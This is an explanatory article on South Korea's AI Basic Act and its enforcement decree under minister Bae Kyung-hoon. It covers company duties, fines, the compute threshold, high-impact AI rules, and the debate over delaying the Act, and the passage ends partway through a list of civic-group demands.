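# Bae Kyung-hoon and the enforcement decree of South Korea's AI Basic Act

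## The AI Basic Act and the minister who inherited it

The AI Basic Act is South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence. It combines state support for the AI industry with duties on companies that supply AI. Translators render the Korean term for "basic law" differently, so the Act is also called the AI Framework Act in English, as in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT (below, the ministry) administers it.

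South Korea changed both its president and the minister responsible for the AI Basic Act after the Act passed but before it took effect. Bae Kyung-hoon, until then the head of LG's AI laboratory, became minister on 16 July 2025. The rules needed to apply the Act were unfinished, and he had six months before it took effect. In that time his ministry completed the enforcement decree, refused to postpone the Act and promised to delay fines for at least a year.

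### How the Act passed

A government strategy of December 2019 first put an AI law on the official agenda. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) traces what followed. The ministry had one of its agencies draft a text, lawmakers introduced eleven bills in the 2020–2024 National Assembly, and a subcommittee approved a merged version in February 2023. The ministry wanted the law to include the principle "allow first, regulate later". Civic groups opposed that clause, the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting it, and the bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended.

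Lawmakers started again in the next Assembly with nineteen bills. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a law firm's note on the vote, counts five from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two joint ones. Everyone wanted a law, though not for the same reason. The People Power Party, then in government, put industrial promotion first, and the Democratic Party, then in opposition, put safety first. The Assembly's science committee merged the nineteen texts on 26 November 2024. During this second attempt the "allow first" clause disappeared and "high-risk AI" became "high-impact AI", a term that Park traces to a Canadian bill. (The Canadian bill itself expired eleven days after the Korean vote.)

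Park sees the result as a trade that put support for industry and regulation into one statute so that each camp got something. According to Park, ministry officials have hinted informally that the regulatory half was included to win progressive votes. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, has been involved in the policymaking, having advised the ministry in 2021 against copying the European Union's model and later worked on proposals to amend the Act. But the layout of the statute is consistent with a trade. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's official English text (KLRI 2026), the chapter on technology and industry has seventeen articles, while the main duties on companies take up six. Park's further claim, that the ministry chose a law covering every sector in order to expand its own jurisdiction, is harder to check.

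The Legislation and Judiciary Committee gave the bill its last real examination on 17 December 2024, when Bae's predecessor, Yoo Sang-im, defended it. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports the exchanges. Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party objected that the bill exempted AI for defence and national security but let a presidential decree define the exemption, which could mean "broadly excluding everything". Yoo replied that the Act should go ahead as a basic law and that separate legislation could cover defence if necessary. Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party objected to the ministry's new power to investigate companies, which was added only when the committee merged the bills. The committee passed the bill despite both objections. Its chairman told members to pass it first and fix the unfinished parts by amendment.

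The full Assembly voted nine days later. Of the 264 members present, 260 voted in favour, one voted against and three abstained (이, 2026, *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*). Members agreed almost unanimously on having a law, but they had put off several of the contested points, agreeing only to return to them later.

In the English version of its release on the Act's passage, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) used "one-year grace period" to mean the year between promulgation and the start date. The phrase causes confusion with the grace period on fines, which was decided separately and later, and began only when the Act took effect.

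### What companies have to do

The duties fall on "AI business operators", companies that either develop and provide AI or offer products or services using AI that another company supplies. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) gives Naver and OpenAI as examples of the first kind and Wrtn, a Korean company with an AI writing service, as a possible example of the second. Someone who only makes a video with OpenAI's Sora is a user and has no duties. The Act also applies to companies abroad if their AI affects the Korean market or Korean users.

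Article 31, on transparency, affects more companies than the rest of the Act. An operator whose product runs on generative AI or high-impact AI must tell users so in advance. The operator must also indicate that generative output was made by AI. If AI-generated sound, images or video are hard to tell from the real thing, the operator must make clear to users that AI made them, though in an artistic work it may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. Park calls the overlap between the last two duties a drafting error and points out that most deepfakes come from ordinary end users, whom the Act does not cover.

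Article 32 applies only to AI systems trained with the largest total amounts of computation. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and send the results to the minister.

Articles 33 to 35 deal with high-impact AI. The Act lists ten fields:

- energy supply
- drinking water
- health care systems
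- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis in criminal investigations
- judgments with a large effect on a person's rights, such as hiring and lending
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public
- the assessment of pupils

A system used in one of these fields qualifies only if it could also seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. The operator decides whether it does before launch and may ask the ministry to confirm the decision. If the system qualifies, Article 34 requires a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results "to the extent technically feasible", a plan for protecting users, human oversight, and records of these measures. The explanation must cover the main criteria behind a result and give an overview of the training data. Under the weaker Article 35, the operator "shall endeavor" to assess the effect on people's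 fundamental rights beforehand. Operators have a commercial incentive to do this because state bodies must give priority consideration to products that have undergone such an assessment.

Unlike the EU's AI Act, the Korean law bans no use of AI outright. Most of its protections are for "users", the people or firms that receive the product, which Park thinks is a basic mistake. A job applicant rejected by a hiring system may never have been its user. Among the duties for high-impact AI, only the impact assessment directly concerns people in that position, and the law requires only an effort to carry it out.

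Finally, Article 36 requires large foreign operators with no address or place of business in Korea to appoint a domestic representative to deal with the ministry on their behalf.

### Which breaches carry a fine

Article 43 sets the ceiling for an administrative fine, a non-criminal money penalty, at 30 million won, or roughly 20,000 US dollars. Only three breaches carry one, according to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, from a professional association for privacy specialists:

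- failing to tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI
- failing to appoint a domestic representative
- failing to obey the ministry's order to suspend or correct something

Summaries by law firms are not always this exact. Cooley, for instance, adds refusing a government inspection, which is not among the three.

Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) lists a corrective order as the sanction for leaving the label off an AI-generated video or running high-impact AI without a risk plan. Under Article 40, the ministry can open a fact-finding investigation when it finds or suspects a violation or receives a complaint, and it can then demand material from the company and inspect it. If it confirms the violation, it can issue a corrective order, and the company risks a fine only if it ignores that order. If the ministry opens few investigations, it will therefore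 impose few fines.

The maximum Korean fine is small in any case. For a foreign firm with yearly revenue of a trillion won, one of the thresholds at which the decree requires a representative, it comes to 0.003% of that revenue. The EU's law allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. An order to suspend a service would presumably hurt such a firm far more than the fine for disobeying it.

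### What the Act left to lower rules

Only the Assembly can change an Act. The enforcement decree ranks below the Act, and the president issues it with the Cabinet's approval and without a vote in the Assembly. The ministry's notices and guidelines rank below the decree. Notices set detailed standards, and guidelines explain with examples how to comply. Guidelines have no binding force of their own, but a company has good reason to follow them when the body that wrote them also investigates.

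Unlike many statutes, the AI Basic Act could not operate without its enforcement decree. Article 32 applies to systems at or above a computing threshold "prescribed by Presidential Decree", so nobody could tell which companies had the duty until the decree set the threshold, later fixed at 10²⁶ operations. The Act also left the decree to set the size at which a foreign firm needs a representative. Article 31 required notices and labels but left their form, and some of the exceptions, to the decree. Article 34 listed its measures in a line each and left their content to the decree and to a ministerial notice, which the minister "may recommend" that operators follow. The decree could also add fields to the high-impact list.

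The text also has an unacknowledged ambiguity about who counts as an operator. If a manufacturer buys another company's tool for screening job applicants, the definitions can be read in two ways. On one reading, the manufacturer is using another company's AI in its business and so has the duties of an operator. On the other, it is only the tool's user, and the developer owes the duties to it. According to Park, the first reading had been the usual one, by analogy with the "deployer" in EU law. The choice affects banks, hospitals and employers across the economy that use AI they did not build and do not sell. The ministry could settle the question in a guideline.

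These delegations gave whoever ran the ministry in 2025 an unusual amount of say over a law that the Assembly had already passed.

### Bae Kyung-hoon

Bae was a manager in SK Telecom's research and development division from 2011 to 2016, then moved to LG as an AI specialist. In December 2020 he became the first head of LG AI Research, which developed several versions of the Exaone AI model during his tenure. Under the Act, a laboratory that develops and provides AI is an AI business operator, so he knew the Act's duties from the perspective of those who would have to meet them. President Lee Jae Myung nominated him in June 2025, and he took office on 16 July after an Assembly confirmation hearing.

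Bae Kyung-hoon is Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Science and ICT. He held both posts on 28 September 2026, when he answered questions before the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, according to Edaily's *빌 게이츠 'AI 경고' 발언에…배경훈 "정부도 안전·신뢰 노력"* (2026). English pages are unreliable on his name and title. Some spell his surname Paik or Baek, some call him a vice minister, which is a lower office, and an English version of a November 2025 release from his own ministry has "Vice Prime Minister". In May 2026 he also took on the role of full-time vice chair of the national AI strategy committee, which the president chairs, after the previous vice chair resigned to run in a by-election, as 이 (2026) reports in *배경훈 부총리, 국가AI전략위도 이끈다…컨트롤타워 공백 차단*. Ha Jung-woo held that post by early November, according to 조 (2026) in *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*.

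In September 2024, before he became minister and while he was still at LG, Bae appeared as an expert witness at the new Assembly's first hearing on the AI bills. He suggested that lawmakers set minimal standards, then refine and amend the law through ongoing public discussion, according to The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly*. The newspaper paraphrased him, so these may not be his exact words. Many participants wanted an Act with only the essential provisions, including Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University. Civic groups pushed in the other direction. Yoo Seung-ik of the watchdog People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy told the hearing that an AI law would need effective enforcement measures to succeed.

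As minister, he has continued to argue for speed, with safeguards alongside it. On 16 September 2026, after the heads of several leading AI companies had called for slower development, he wrote on social media that South Korea had no room to slow down. He said the country should press the accelerator on research and industrial use, but that it also needed brakes that work properly. *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'* (안, 2026) quotes the post at length. He specified a computing threshold or a date for the first fine in neither the post nor his 2024 testimony. The testimony suggests he would be comfortable starting with light rules and correcting them later, and the Act he inherited left him plenty of room to do that.

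## How the decree was drafted and what it settled

### A year of drafting

The ministry announced the drafting of the enforcement decree on 15 January 2025, under Bae's predecessor, Yoo Sang-im, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. Lee (2026) notes in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an analysis for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, that the ministry meant to publish a draft by the end of June but missed that date. The first draft came out when the ministry took it to the new National AI Strategy Committee on 8 September, just under eight weeks after Bae took office.

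According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*, a ministry official said at the time that a task force of more than 80 private-sector experts had worked on the rules and that the ministry had gathered opinions at 74 meetings. The official also promised "only the minimum necessary regulations", a phrase the ministry kept using afterwards. Most of the months of preparation were under Yoo, so Bae probably inherited much of the draft along with the Act.

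On 17 September the ministry released drafts of two notices and five guidelines. CCIA (2025), a Washington trade group for technology companies, said the guidelines ran to 400 pages. After an informal round of comments, the ministry revised the decree and opened the formal comment period, which ran from 12 November to 22 December.

Bae commented on the draft in the release of 12 November. The English version, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), quotes him calling the decree an "institutional cornerstone" for making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. He also promised to gather opinions from the field so that the final text would serve the Act's two aims of developing the industry and building safety and trust. Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* translates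 the ambition more loosely as becoming "a global leader in AI". Bae spoke about the decree as a whole, and the reasons for particular provisions come from the ministry's text and its officials.

The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026 as Presidential Decree No. 36053, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, and it took effect with the Act the next day. The English release of November wrongly gives the start date as 26 January, in one place with the year 2022. The ministry had planned to finish the decree by the end of 2025. Companies had seen drafts for four months before the signing.

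### Notices and labels

The Act required operators to notify users in advance and to label AI output, but did not specify how. Under the decree, an operator can give the notice in a contract, a manual or terms of service, on the screen or the product, or on a sign where it provides the service. For ordinary generative output, it can use either a label that people can perceive or one that only machines can read, such as an invisible watermark. Deepfakes need a label that users will clearly recognise, and the operator must consider users' age and physical condition when designing it.

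An operator needs no notice or label when the use of AI is obvious, for instance from the product's name, or when it uses the AI only for its own internal business. The ministry can add exceptions by issuing a notice, a power it justified by saying the technology was likely to change. The internal-use exception could matter a good deal in hiring, because an employer that screens applicants with an AI tool might argue that this is internal business. If that argument succeeded, nobody would have to tell the applicants.

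The guideline that the ministry published on 21 January also sets different rules for output that stays inside a service and output that leaves it. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* describes both sets of rules. A chatbot can show a notice before use or a logo on the screen, and a game can announce its use of AI at login or mark the characters that AI controls. If users can download or share the output, the operator must either put a visible or audible mark on it or embed machine-readable data and tell the user in text or speech that AI made it. The distinction is sensible because someone who receives a forwarded picture has not seen the notice shown to the chatbot's user.

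*통합적 접근의 명암* (2025), a report from another Washington think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argued for dropping compulsory labels altogether. It said that watermarks are technically fragile and that labels do not stop disinformation or copyright infringement, so they may give people false confidence. ITIF preferred voluntary standards for recording where content came from. Article 31 of the Act itself requires the labels, so no decree could have dropped them.

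CCIA accepted disclosure but wanted the duty to fall on the "deployer", the company that builds AI into a product for consumers. It argued that a developer abroad often cannot see how its customers adapt or present a model. It also wanted one clear label to satisfy the Act's overlapping requirements, and it wanted Korea to recognise disclosures made under equivalent foreign rules. The ministry's January briefing partly met the first request by assigning the transparency duties to the business that directly provides the AI product or service. The argument continued in July 2026, when Ahn Cheol-soo, an opposition lawmaker, proposed making developers responsible for machine-readable labels and service companies for visible ones (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*).

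The guidelines did not end the practical confusion either. By late September 2026 the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of them about transparency, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026).

### The computing threshold

The decree sets the threshold for the safety duties in Article 32 at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The total covers the whole of training, so a slow computer can reach it if it trains for long enough. The English release wrongly gives the unit as operations "per second", which would measure a computer's speed.

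A common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or fragment of a word in the training data). For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, that gives:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

Such a model is well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but reaches only 36% of South Korea's. To cross the Korean threshold with a model of the same size, its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens.

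To explain the figure, the ministry cited an American national security memorandum in September 2025 and California's law on frontier AI, which also uses 10²⁶, in November. At the September briefing, the ministry also said that no model in South Korea or elsewhere yet met the standard, though it expected some to do so soon, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*.

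Article 32 covers a system only if it meets the computation requirement, uses cutting-edge technology, and poses a level of risk that could broadly and significantly affect people's fundamental rights. These three conditions were unchanged in September 2026, when American AI executives' calls for slower development revived Korean interest in them and *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (윤, 2026) set them out again.

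The ministry appears not to have publicly found that any system met all three conditions in 2026. The largest American models had very probably passed the 10²⁶ threshold by then, but developers seldom publish their training totals, and the other two conditions require judgement. The operator of a system several times over the threshold could still argue that the system posed no broad risk to fundamental rights.

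CCIA conceded that the safety duties are not strict and resemble what companies already do voluntarily, but it objected to using training computation to decide which systems they cover. It argued that as training becomes more efficient, developers can build capable models with less computation. It cited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that would not be covered despite performing about as well as models that were. CCIA also complained that the rule applies to AI systems rather than to the underlying models, so several products built on one model might each need a separate risk assessment. ITIF also wanted to abolish the threshold, and proposed that South Korea's AI Safety Institute test systems after their release instead.

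The efficiency objection is good and gets stronger every year. Still, a developer can calculate its total training compute before launch, whereas a performance threshold would need an agreed test and someone to run it. I am much less convinced by CCIA's other complaint, that the rule discriminates against American companies and might breach trade commitments.

 The line is ten times higher than the EU's and applies to developers of any nationality.

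### Which systems count as high-impact

The decree keeps the Act's ten high-impact fields, although it could have added more. Under the decree, whether a system in one of those fields counts as high-impact depends on its effect on life, safety and basic rights, how severe and frequent the risks are, and the particular features of the field. The ministry's guideline makes this a two-step test, first of the field and then of the seriousness of the risk.

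A column by the lawyer Lee Keun-woo, in 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, illustrates the second step with two AI tools that both belong to the field of hiring. One corrects spelling in job applications and only assists a person, while the other scores and ranks the applicants and in effect decides who is rejected.

At the January briefing, the ministry treated systems as controllable, and so not high-impact, if a person intervenes in the final decision. This exclusion greatly narrows the category. The Act lists hospitals, lenders, employers and schools, but Kim reports in *South Korea enforces world's first comprehensive AI law* that, on the day the Act took effect, the government said only autonomous vehicles at Level 4 or above currently qualified. Such vehicles drive themselves without a human ready to take over.

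Lee Keun-woo warns companies against relying too heavily on the exclusion. If a recruiter copies the AI's ranking, a human name on the approval form is unlikely to be enough, and a system that gives the recruiter only an "approve" button may be evidence that the review was a formality. His reading seems closer to the purpose of the Act, but it leaves companies unsure how much checking their staff must do.

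A company that cannot decide may ask the ministry for confirmation. The November draft gave the ministry 30 days to answer and allowed one extension of up to 30 more if it gave written reasons. Under the September draft, a company that disagreed with the answer had ten days to request a second review, and the ministry then had another 30 days to consult an expert panel and reply. The panel only advises, and the government makes the decision. When the ministry opened its online application page in January 2026, it told companies to do their own review first and apply only if they still needed confirmation.

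CCIA thought the procedure too slow for companies waiting to launch a product. It proposed a fast track of perhaps 15 days for systems unlikely to qualify as high-impact, or else protection from liability for companies that launched on a reasonable judgement that proved wrong. In August 2026 Lee Keun-woo was still advising companies to allow for the wait in their launch schedules. He also told them to keep a written record even when they conclude that a system is not high-impact, because without one they cannot prove that they reviewed it.

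Korean critics worried more about what the criteria would fail to cover. The National Human Rights Commission warned that the decree's lack of clarity would probably create gaps and loopholes, and civic groups objected that the thresholds and requirements did too little to protect people, as Lee recounts in the Stimson analysis. The ministry responded to complaints about vagueness by saying it would add to the guidelines during the grace period on fines. Eichen was more positive, writing in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the decree and guidelines "go a long way" in clarifying a law that had offered little detail.

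They did not settle who counts as an operator. CCIA had asked the ministry to define a "user" as the person "who ultimately receives the final AI product or service" (CCIA's English text), so that a company building AI into its own service could not also be a user. Lee Keun-woo assumes that a car parts maker falls within the hiring field if it uses AI to select applicants, even though it sells no AI. In November 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) still reported criticism that nobody could be sure which company owed which duty.

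### Duties for high-impact systems

For a system that qualifies, the decree details the measures that Article 34 of the Act only names. The operator must publish the main points of its plans for managing risk and explaining results, its measures to protect users, and the name and contact details of the person who supervises the system. It may withhold trade secrets. It must also keep records for five years.

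CCIA argued that the Act does not require companies to publish their internal risk policies, and that the ministry could inspect these documents in confidence. If the decree did require publication, CCIA wanted the exemption for trade secrets to also cover personal data, security details and commercially sensitive information. According to Shin & Kim, the final decree still requires publication and mentions only trade secrets as an exemption.

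The ministry was more accommodating about duplicated work. A company that uses a developer's system without significantly changing its function can rely on the required measures the developer has already taken. CCIA wanted the main responsibility to fall on the deployer instead, arguing that risk depends on where and how a company uses a system.

An operator can also meet some obligations under the AI Basic Act by complying with other Korean laws. A company that has taken equivalent measures under the Digital Medical Products Act, for example, does not have to repeat them. The ministry worked out this arrangement with the regulators for medicines, finance, nuclear safety, trade and personal data, and said its purpose was to avoid duplicate regulation. How well patients and borrowers are protected will therefore depend partly on those other laws.

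Impact assessments remained voluntary, as the Act intended, but the decree requires an operator who conducts one to identify the groups affected, the rights at stake, the nature and extent of the effects, how people use the system, the measures used to evaluate it, the steps for preventing harm and compensating for any loss, and a plan for improvements. The ministry gives the example of a hiring system that discriminates against job seekers by sex. CCIA asked the ministry to make deployers primarily responsible and to accept assessments done under international standards. ITIF saw the high-impact rules as paperwork. It wanted each ministry instead to set measurable results for AI in its own field and have a public institute test whether systems achieved them.

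### Foreign companies and the final changes

The decree requires a foreign operator to appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of these thresholds:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year
- an average of at least one million Korean users a day over the last three months of the previous year

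The ministry said it had aligned the revenue thresholds with existing Korean laws on communications networks and personal data. The September coverage named OpenAI and Google as companies that would have to comply. The second threshold is by far the easiest to reach. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, converts it to about 6.6 million dollars. ITIF wanted to remove the revenue and user thresholds from the law because they subject foreign companies to extra supervision based on their size, whether or not their systems are dangerous. But the ministry can visit a Korean company's offices, and it needs someone to contact at a foreign one.

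The final decree left the November draft's thresholds and most of its other provisions unchanged. MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* reported that the government would finalise the text largely as drafted. One change may reflect comments from CCIA, which had asked the ministry to move the three conditions for the safety duties from the guidelines into binding text. The November release described the computing figure as the threshold and allowed for further risk criteria, whereas accounts of the final decree present all three conditions as part of the law.

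The clearest change concerns a fourth trigger for appointing a representative. The November draft would have required a foreign company below all the thresholds to appoint one if the ministry had asked it for material after an incident involving its AI service. The final decree requires this only if the ministry has fined the company for disobeying an order to suspend or correct something. The ministry therefore gets a local contact at such a company only after it has investigated, issued an order and imposed a fine, rather than at the start of an inquiry into an accident. It had already promised to impose almost no fines for at least a year.

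## The calls to delay the Act and the ministry's refusal

Companies began asking for more time in February 2025, almost eleven months before the president signed the decree. Reports of the debate use "delay", "suspension", "moratorium" and "grace period" loosely, and the words cover three different proposals. Each would have had a different effect on 22 January 2026:

| Proposal | State support for industry | Duties on companies | Fines |
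|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone the whole Act | Starts later | Start later | Start later |
| Suspend the duties | Starts on time | Start later | Little left to fine |
| Suspend only the fines | Starts on time | Start on time | Start later |

Hardly anyone seems to have wanted to postpone the whole Act, since the industry wanted the support it promised. The argument was over whether to suspend the duties or only the fines. If the duties were suspended, a company could lawfully run a chatbot without telling users that it was AI, whereas if only the fines were suspended, this would still be illegal but the company would not be fined.

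Only the Assembly could adopt the proposals to move the start date or suspend the duties, because the Act itself sets both. The ministry could hold back on fines by itself.

### The first requests

On 25 February 2025, Park Seong-ho, chairman of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, asked the Assembly's science committee on the industry's behalf to start the promotional parts of the Act first and phase in the regulatory parts after a grace period of two to three years. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*, he argued that South Korea would be the first country to apply such a law in full, so starting with regulation could burden the whole industry. This is a fair point, because the first country to apply a law has no foreign practice or court rulings to draw on.

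Park Seong-ho also worried that a competitor could trigger an investigation of a company by complaining in bad faith. The ministry had said it would investigate as little as possible, and its November draft of the decree allowed the ministry to skip an investigation if someone had complained for an improper purpose.

Under Bae's predecessor, the ministry had already chosen to have the law enacted first and supplement it later. When 65 experts formed a group to seek amendments in March 2025, a senior ministry official explained that the ministry had made this choice because AI was developing too fast to wait, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*.

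In April, Hwang Jung-a of the Democratic Party introduced a bill to grant the requested delay. MLex's *Lawmakers propose delaying regulation measures in South Korea AI law* (2025) reports that Articles 31 to 35, which contain nearly all the duties on companies, would start three years late, in January 2029. Hwang argued that, with global competition intensifying, the country could miss its best chance of becoming an AI power if it regulated too early. Her bill did not delay Article 36, so large foreign companies would still have needed a representative in Korea from the day the Act took effect, while Korean companies would have had almost no duties until 2029.

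Her party had been the one that put safety first when the Assembly negotiated the Act, so support for delaying it came from both sides.

### Bae's answer in July and the ministry's in September

At his confirmation hearing on 14 July 2025, Bae told a lawmaker that he supported revising the Act to suspend its provision on fines, even before it took effect, according to Choonsik Yoo (2025), in *South Korea science minister nominee backs delaying AI law's fine provision*. Financial News' *Candidate for Minister Baek Kyung-hoon* (2025), which misspells his name, reports a more guarded answer, in which he said that promoting the industry required some time before fines began, that this was a personal opinion, and that he would announce a position promptly if appointed.

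Neither account of the hearing reports that he supported suspending the duties, which the internet industry wanted, although he had left LG only two weeks earlier. He had also chaired the software industry association's council on very large AI models. Venture Square's *The Super-Large AI Promotion Council Holds a Discussion Forum* records that the council announced a forum on the Act in early 2025 with speakers from Naver, KT and SK Telecom.

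When the ministry presented the draft decree on 8 September, it refused to suspend the regulatory provisions but said it would offer a grace period on fines. Choonsik Yoo's *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions* (2025) adds that the ministry dismissed fears that the law would deter the domestic industry, and that the refusal left open the possibility of trade tensions with the United States. The ministry had not decided how long the grace period would last, but in November it said it would be at least a year.

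The ministry is on record as refusing a delay. As its head, Bae was answerable for the refusal, but he does not appear to have made any widely reported statement on delay at the Assembly's audit that autumn or around the Act's start date in January.

### Whether the position changed

The position on what to suspend did not change between July and September. Bae spoke about fines at the hearing, and his ministry then offered to suspend them. This also fits his 2024 testimony in favour of minimal standards that lawmakers would refine later.

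Bae had supported an amendment, but the ministry chose a grace period that it could run without the Assembly. An amendment would have been safer for companies because it would have put the suspension into law, whereas the ministry can lengthen, end or make exceptions to its own grace period.

The Assembly had time to change the Act before it took effect, so a lack of time does not explain the ministry's refusal to delay it. MLex's *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved* reports that the Assembly passed a first amendment in December 2025, which dealt with institutional matters such as the reorganised presidential AI committee. The government promulgated an amended text on 20 January 2026, two days before the start date, and the duties still began on schedule. Perhaps the ministry wanted to avoid committing itself.

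The ministry's own documents make the refusal look less firm. Min, a privacy lawyer, quotes them in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. The ministry wrote that the grace period should have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". On that description, it refused to suspend the duties but assured companies that the effect would be the same. Min concludes that the law's regulatory functions are largely symbolic. The article is an opinion piece, and it calls the grace period "multi-year" when the ministry had set no length. Still, the quoted phrase weakens the case for describing September as a victory for regulation.

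A grace period is not quite a moratorium, because the duties are law from the first day. A business customer can insist on them in a contract, and a company that ignores them has to explain itself if something goes wrong. In *New sweeping AI law leaves tech industry unsure, unprepared*, Eo (2025) quotes an unnamed executive at a global platform company who expected to have to define responsibilities in contracts and terms of service for Korea alone. The executive also said there was a strong chance that the company would delay launching services there.

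### The pressure before the start date

The calls for delay continued after the ministry refused. In October 2025 the Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents global makers of business software, asked the Assembly to suspend the duties and supported the pending bills to do so (Choonsik Yoo, *Software trade group urges South Korea to delay AI law's regulatory provisions*, 2025). BSA (2025) wanted the Assembly to settle the definition of high-impact AI, and the division of responsibility between developers and the companies that deploy their systems, in the Act itself. This was probably the best argument for suspending the duties, because if the faults are in the Act, no decree or guideline can fully correct them, and companies will build compliance systems around definitions that may change. In a second filing on 22 December, BSA asked the ministry to suspend the duties, though by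 then only the Assembly could have done so.

An official of the internet association said in The Korea Times' *AI law set to be implemented next month amid biz concerns* (2025) that the decree would be final only shortly before the Act took effect, leaving too little time to prepare, especially for start-ups. Another industry official warned that some companies might have to change or suspend services abruptly after 22 January. Although drafts had been public since September, a small company has good reason not to spend money complying with one.

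A widely quoted survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups by Startup Alliance, a network for entrepreneurs, found that only 2% were preparing concrete plans for the Act. Another 48.5% did not know the law well and were unprepared, and 48.5% knew of it but had not prepared adequately. Most newspapers reported the unprepared share as 98%, although the two groups add up to 97%.

The survey is good evidence that start-ups were not ready, but weaker evidence for a delay. It did not show how many of the firms would have serious duties, and under the government's interpretation almost no existing system counted as high-impact. If nearly half of the firms still did not know the law well a year after the Assembly passed it, they needed someone to explain it to them, which a later start date alone would not have done.

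Jung Ju-yeon, a policy analyst at Startup Alliance, made a stronger argument in Eo's article. Many start-ups work in health care and education, where a product might count as high-impact, and she expected them to avoid such fields from the planning stage. This effect would be hard to see, because counts of investigations or fines don't include products that were never built.

The campaign's best example was the European Union, where the Commission proposed in November 2025 to ease the AI Act and postpone its rules for high-risk systems. Financial News' *World's First Implementation of AI Law* (2025), an editorial, put the postponement at 16 months and treated it as settled, though it was still a proposal. The editorial argued that Europe was slowing regulation because it was behind the United States and China, and that South Korea should consider why. It also said that Japan, which relies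 on self-regulation, was attracting Korean AI start-ups.

Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, made a more careful argument in Eo's article. He said it was unrealistic to regulate before building the necessary guidelines and institutions, which the Commission had concluded were not ready. He proposed that regulators consider postponing everything from investigation to enforcement, unless deliberate misconduct or gross negligence had created a serious risk.

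The comparison with Europe supports suspending the duties rather than postponing the whole Act, because parts of the EU's law were already in force. The comparison is also inexact. The EU requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment, a formal check against the law's requirements, before sale. South Korea leaves the first judgement to the operator, and its fines are small. A country with lighter duties has less reason to postpone them, although even light duties can cause trouble if they are vague.

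### The replies to the ministry

Another editorial, Financial News' *As the 'AI Basic Act' Becomes the First in the World* (2026), reports that the government defended the start date by saying that the Act was mainly a tool for promoting industry and that clear rules would help companies decide where to invest. According to Kim, the ministry also said that existing telecommunications and network laws were not written for AI-generated content or algorithmic discrimination. This argument about gaps in the law was stronger than the one about clarity. A delay would have left the gaps open, but the Act had not yet provided clarity in January 2026, when some companies still could not tell whether they were operators or users.

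Companies replied that fines had never been their main worry. An official at a Korean internet company told Eo that a fact-finding investigation could damage trust in a brand, and that even the possibility of one could hold back business decisions. The January editorial reported fears that a company labeled a lawbreaker would struggle to stay in business. This was a strong objection to the September offer, which covered only fines. But by January the ministry had also agreed to hold off on most investigations, which brought its position close to Lee Seong-yeob's proposal.

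The editorial also compared the Act with the Serious Accidents Punishment Act, a workplace safety law that drove companies to spend heavily on legal advice despite promises of guidance. This comparison was less convincing, because the workplace law can send executives to prison. According to Macao News, some start-ups also complained that the Act regulated every Korean company but only the largest foreign ones. The size thresholds decide only which foreign companies need a representative. Smaller foreign companies have the same duties as Korean firms, though it is unclear whether the ministry could enforce those duties abroad.

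Civic groups instead wanted stronger regulation. In April 2025 they asked the ministry to widen the high-impact category and to let people they recommended take part in the drafting, according to MLex's *Enhance safeguards in AI law decrees, South Korea civil society groups demand* (2025). Lee (2025) reports in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* that by November some were calling the regulation "virtually non-existent".

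A coalition of unions, consumer bodies and digital rights groups set out the fullest case on 29 December in the *Korea CSO Joint Statement*. It urged the government to accept the National Human Rights Commission's recommendations, among them:

- treating emotion recognition in workplaces and schools as high-impact AI
- protecting people affected by a system who are not its users
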